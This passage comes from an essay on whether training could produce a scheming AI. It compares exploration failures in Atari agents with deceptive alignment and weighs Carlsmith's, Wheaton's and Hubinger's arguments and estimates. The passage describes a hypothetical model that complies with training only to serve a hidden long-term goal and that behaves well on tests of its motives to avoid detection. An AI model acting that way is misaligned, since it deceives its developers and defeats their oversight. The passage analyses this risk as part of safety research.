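All of these changes appeared in the models' visible behaviour. A schemer would hide its motives and have to plan over long periods, and none of these experiments trained for that. The experiments count against the assumption that a model can acquire only dispositions it has sampled and been rewarded for, but they don't test Carlsmith's narrower doubt about whether a small extension of a model's goals would raise its reward.

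### How researchers chose the failures

Papers that introduce a new method usually test it where old methods fail. Bellemare and colleagues tested their novelty bonus on five "hard" games, chosen from 60 because taking occasional random actions was an inefficient way to explore them. Anyone who looked only at those five games would see ordinary exploration struggle every time and would miss the other 55.

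A task can also be hard only for the first method researchers tried on it. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* points out that researchers classed these games as hard because DQN did badly on them. With Rainbow, occasional random actions did about as well as exploration bonuses on five of the six hard games tested, and the paper concludes that researchers should revisit the classification.

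This selection makes failures to explore look more common than they are. It also favours one type of failure, since a task where random actions never reach a reward is a good test for a novelty bonus. A task with a measurable low-reward region is harder to find and less useful for that purpose.

A schemer would also be harder to notice than a stuck agent, because a stuck agent has a low score, while a schemer would score well and behave well on tests of its motives. The absence of known schemers is therefore weaker evidence about what training can reach than the absence of agents that solve Pitfall by chance.

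### The case on each side

The strongest case that training can't reach a schemer is that scheming requires several properties at once. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four, including goal-directed behaviour and concern for what happens after the episode. A model with only some of them may gain nothing, and a long-term goal without an understanding of training could reduce its reward. Developers can increase that penalty early in training. Large runs rarely overcame comparable obstacles with the task's reward alone. On this view, the gradient would correct a model's faulty goal long before it produced a schemer.

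The argument that training could reach a scheming model starts with a model that has already learned from human text how people deceive and how training works. Such a model earns reward from the beginning, so it doesn't have to discover a distant reward through exploration. It could acquire a long-term goal that doesn't lower its reward, and only later see that complying with training would serve that goal. A small tendency to scheme could also grow because each increase in it raised reward. In real language models, narrow rewards have led to broad changes in character, and motives that produce the same answers earn the same reward.

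The case against is stronger on what the stuck agents show. Carlsmith's objection depends on whether small changes to a model's goals would raise its reward, and we can't learn that from the agents stuck in Atari games.

This does not make scheming likely either. Hubinger put the chance at about 90% if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments without limit, though he asked readers not to take the figure too seriously. Wheaton put it under 1% by default. The two forecasts assume different kinds of training, but the gap mostly reflects disagreement about which goals models form and when they come to understand their training. In *Sticky goals*, Hubinger proposed testing his account directly on a model that first learns faulty goals, then learns enough about its training to do better by pursuing what the trainers want.
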